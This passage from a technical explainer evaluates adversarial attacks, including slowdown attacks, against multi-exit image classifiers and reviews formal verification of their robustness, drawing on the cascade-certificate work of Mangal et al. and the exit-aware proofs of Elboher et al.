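| PGD, exits 1 and 2 | 54.6% | 58% | 26% | 16% | 49% |
| PGD, exits 2 and 3 | 51.7% | 46% | 31% | 23% | 55% |
| PGD, all exits | 52.5% | 55% | 27% | 18% | 51% |
| Path-aware | 47.3% | 42% | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Square Attack | 56.8% | 47% | 30% | 23% | 55% |
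| Slowdown | 66.0% | 2% | 6% | 92% | 96% |
| Worst result for each image | 43.8% | | | | 97% |

The last row reports the worst accuracy and the highest computation separately, so the two figures can come from different attacks on the same image. The next table shows failures by exit. It counts an image at every exit where some attack made it fail, so the last column adds up to more than the 56.2 percent of images that failed at least once.

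| Exit | Clean images stopping there | Accuracy on those images | Images broken through this exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 87% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | 35% |

The threshold sweep and the static baselines fit into one table:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Computation, clean | Computation, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.80 and 0.75 | 85.9% | 41.6% | 44% | 93% |
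| Thresholds 0.90 and 0.85 (deployed) | 87.1% | 43.8% | 53% | 96% |
| Thresholds 0.97 and 0.95 | 87.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 99% |
| Exit rule off | 87.6% | 45.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Static network, same backbone | 87.2% | 46.0% | 98% | 98% |
| Smaller static network | 84.3% | 42.1% | 53% | 53% |

A tester who attacked only the last exit would have reported 53.9 percent, about 10 points too high. The static network with the same clean accuracy as the deployed model scores 2.2 points higher but needs almost twice the computation on clean images. The smaller static network, which matches the deployed model's computation on clean images, scores 1.7 points lower, but an attacker cannot slow it down. With 1,000 images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the tester would need more images before relying on either difference.

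### What a proof has to cover

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and formal verification can give a lower one. A verifier analyzes all the images within the perturbation limit at once. In the 100-picture example, if a verifier proved 25 correctly classified pictures safe, the true robust accuracy would lie between 25 and 40 percent, with 15 pictures undecided.

Cascades show that proofs about each exit are not enough to establish the robustness of the whole model. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) builds a cascade by training one network, removing the examples it can certify, and training the next network on the rest. Each certificate can be correct for its own network without reliably holding for the cascade.

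Suppose network 1 can't certify its answer for a picture of a cat, but network 2 certifies "cat". A small perturbation might make network 1 certify "dog", and the cascade would then return "dog". Network 2 would still output "cat", as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade would no longer use that answer. Mangal and colleagues attacked a cascade whose answers were correct and supposedly certified on 97 percent of a test set, and reduced its accuracy to as little as 11 percent. In almost all their experiments, the attacked cascade's accuracy was below the certified accuracy of its best single network.

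A proof of robustness for a multi-exit model has to include the exit rule. Let m be the class that the model gives the original picture. Elboher and colleagues look for an altered picture within the limit that gives another class a probability above the threshold at exit i, while m stays below the threshold at every earlier exit. At the last exit, the other class only needs a higher probability than m. If no such picture exists for any exit, no alteration within the limit can change the model's answer. The tester has to check separately whether m is the correct class.

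Their basic algorithm examines every exit and every other class. By their count, that takes 19 queries for a network with two early exits and ten classes, and 199 with 100 classes. Two shortcuts save most of the work. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, m is "cat", and the verifier has found a lower limit for the probability of "cat" at exit 1 over all the permitted pictures:

| Lowest probability of "cat" at exit 1 | What follows |
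|---|---|
| 0.93 | Every permitted picture stops here as "cat", so the proof is complete |
| 0.60 | No other class can reach 0.90, so no picture stops here with a wrong answer, and the verifier moves on to exit 2 |
| 0.05 | Another class might reach 0.90, so the verifier has to check each class separately |

Elboher and colleagues split each query into one query per condition because their verifier, Alpha-Beta CROWN, could not handle several conditions joined by "and" in the way these queries need. Proving that one condition is impossible rules out the whole combination. But if each condition is possible on its own, different pictures may satisfy them, so a tester who splits queries this way should run every reported counterexample through the deployed model.

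Their experiments cover only a threshold on the highest probability. If a model draws its exits at random, a proof would have to cover every set of exits it might draw, unless the aim were to bound the probability of an error. If a controller reacts to the device's load, the proof would have to hold at every exit where the load could stop the computation.

### How far verification scales

Each ReLU unit in a network either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes that choice for every unit, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. But each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. If all the permitted pictures stop at the same exit, the verifier only has to consider the layers before it. With ten units per layer, two layers have about a million combinations and six have about 10¹⁸. Verifiers rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the worst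 case the work still grows this fast.

Elboher and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per example on a laptop-class Apple M3 chip. These are the average times for the proofs that succeeded:

| Network and dataset | Basic algorithm | With both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer fully connected network, MNIST | 13 s | 1.1 s |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 57 s | 7.3 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 409 s | 43 s |
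| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | no proofs | 1,532 s |

The VGG-16 average is close to the cut-off and excludes every attempt that timed out, so it understates how hard that network is. The number of undecided cases is also unclear, because the paper describes 100 examples at each of five limits but lists 652 undecided cases for MNIST alone.

Early exits can make proofs faster. For ResNet-18, the total time for successful proofs fell from 1.55 hours without exits to 0.37 hours with them, and a run on an Nvidia A100 gave a similar ratio. The proof ended at the first exit for 37 of the 39 safe pictures that normally stopped there. Elboher and colleagues take this as a sign that permitted perturbations rarely change the exit. But the count includes only pictures that the verifier proved safe, which are the least likely to sit near a threshold.

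The perturbation limits are a more serious restriction. On CIFAR-100, at a limit of 0.001, the verifier proved 14 of 25 pictures safe with exits and none without. On a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is about a quarter of one brightness level, so an ordinary image file could not store any of the permitted changes. At 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, the verifier found counterexamples for 20 of the 25 pictures and left the other 5 undecided. The usual limit in attack experiments, 8/255, is about three times as large as 0.01. These networks had no adversarial training, and such training might have made more pictures provably safe at larger limits.

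Undecided cases can also distort comparisons between models. Elboher and colleagues placed a single exit after either block 1 or block 2 of a ResNet-18 and ran 420 queries on each version:

| Exit position | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Safe, as a share of decided cases | Possible range for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 121 | 109 | 190 | 53% | 29–74% |
| After block 2 | 85 | 108 | 227 | 44% | 20–74% |

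The experiment shows that an earlier exit makes robustness easier to prove, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that an earlier exit makes the network more robust. The two versions have almost the same number of unsafe cases, and the difference is in how many of the other cases the verifier could prove safe.
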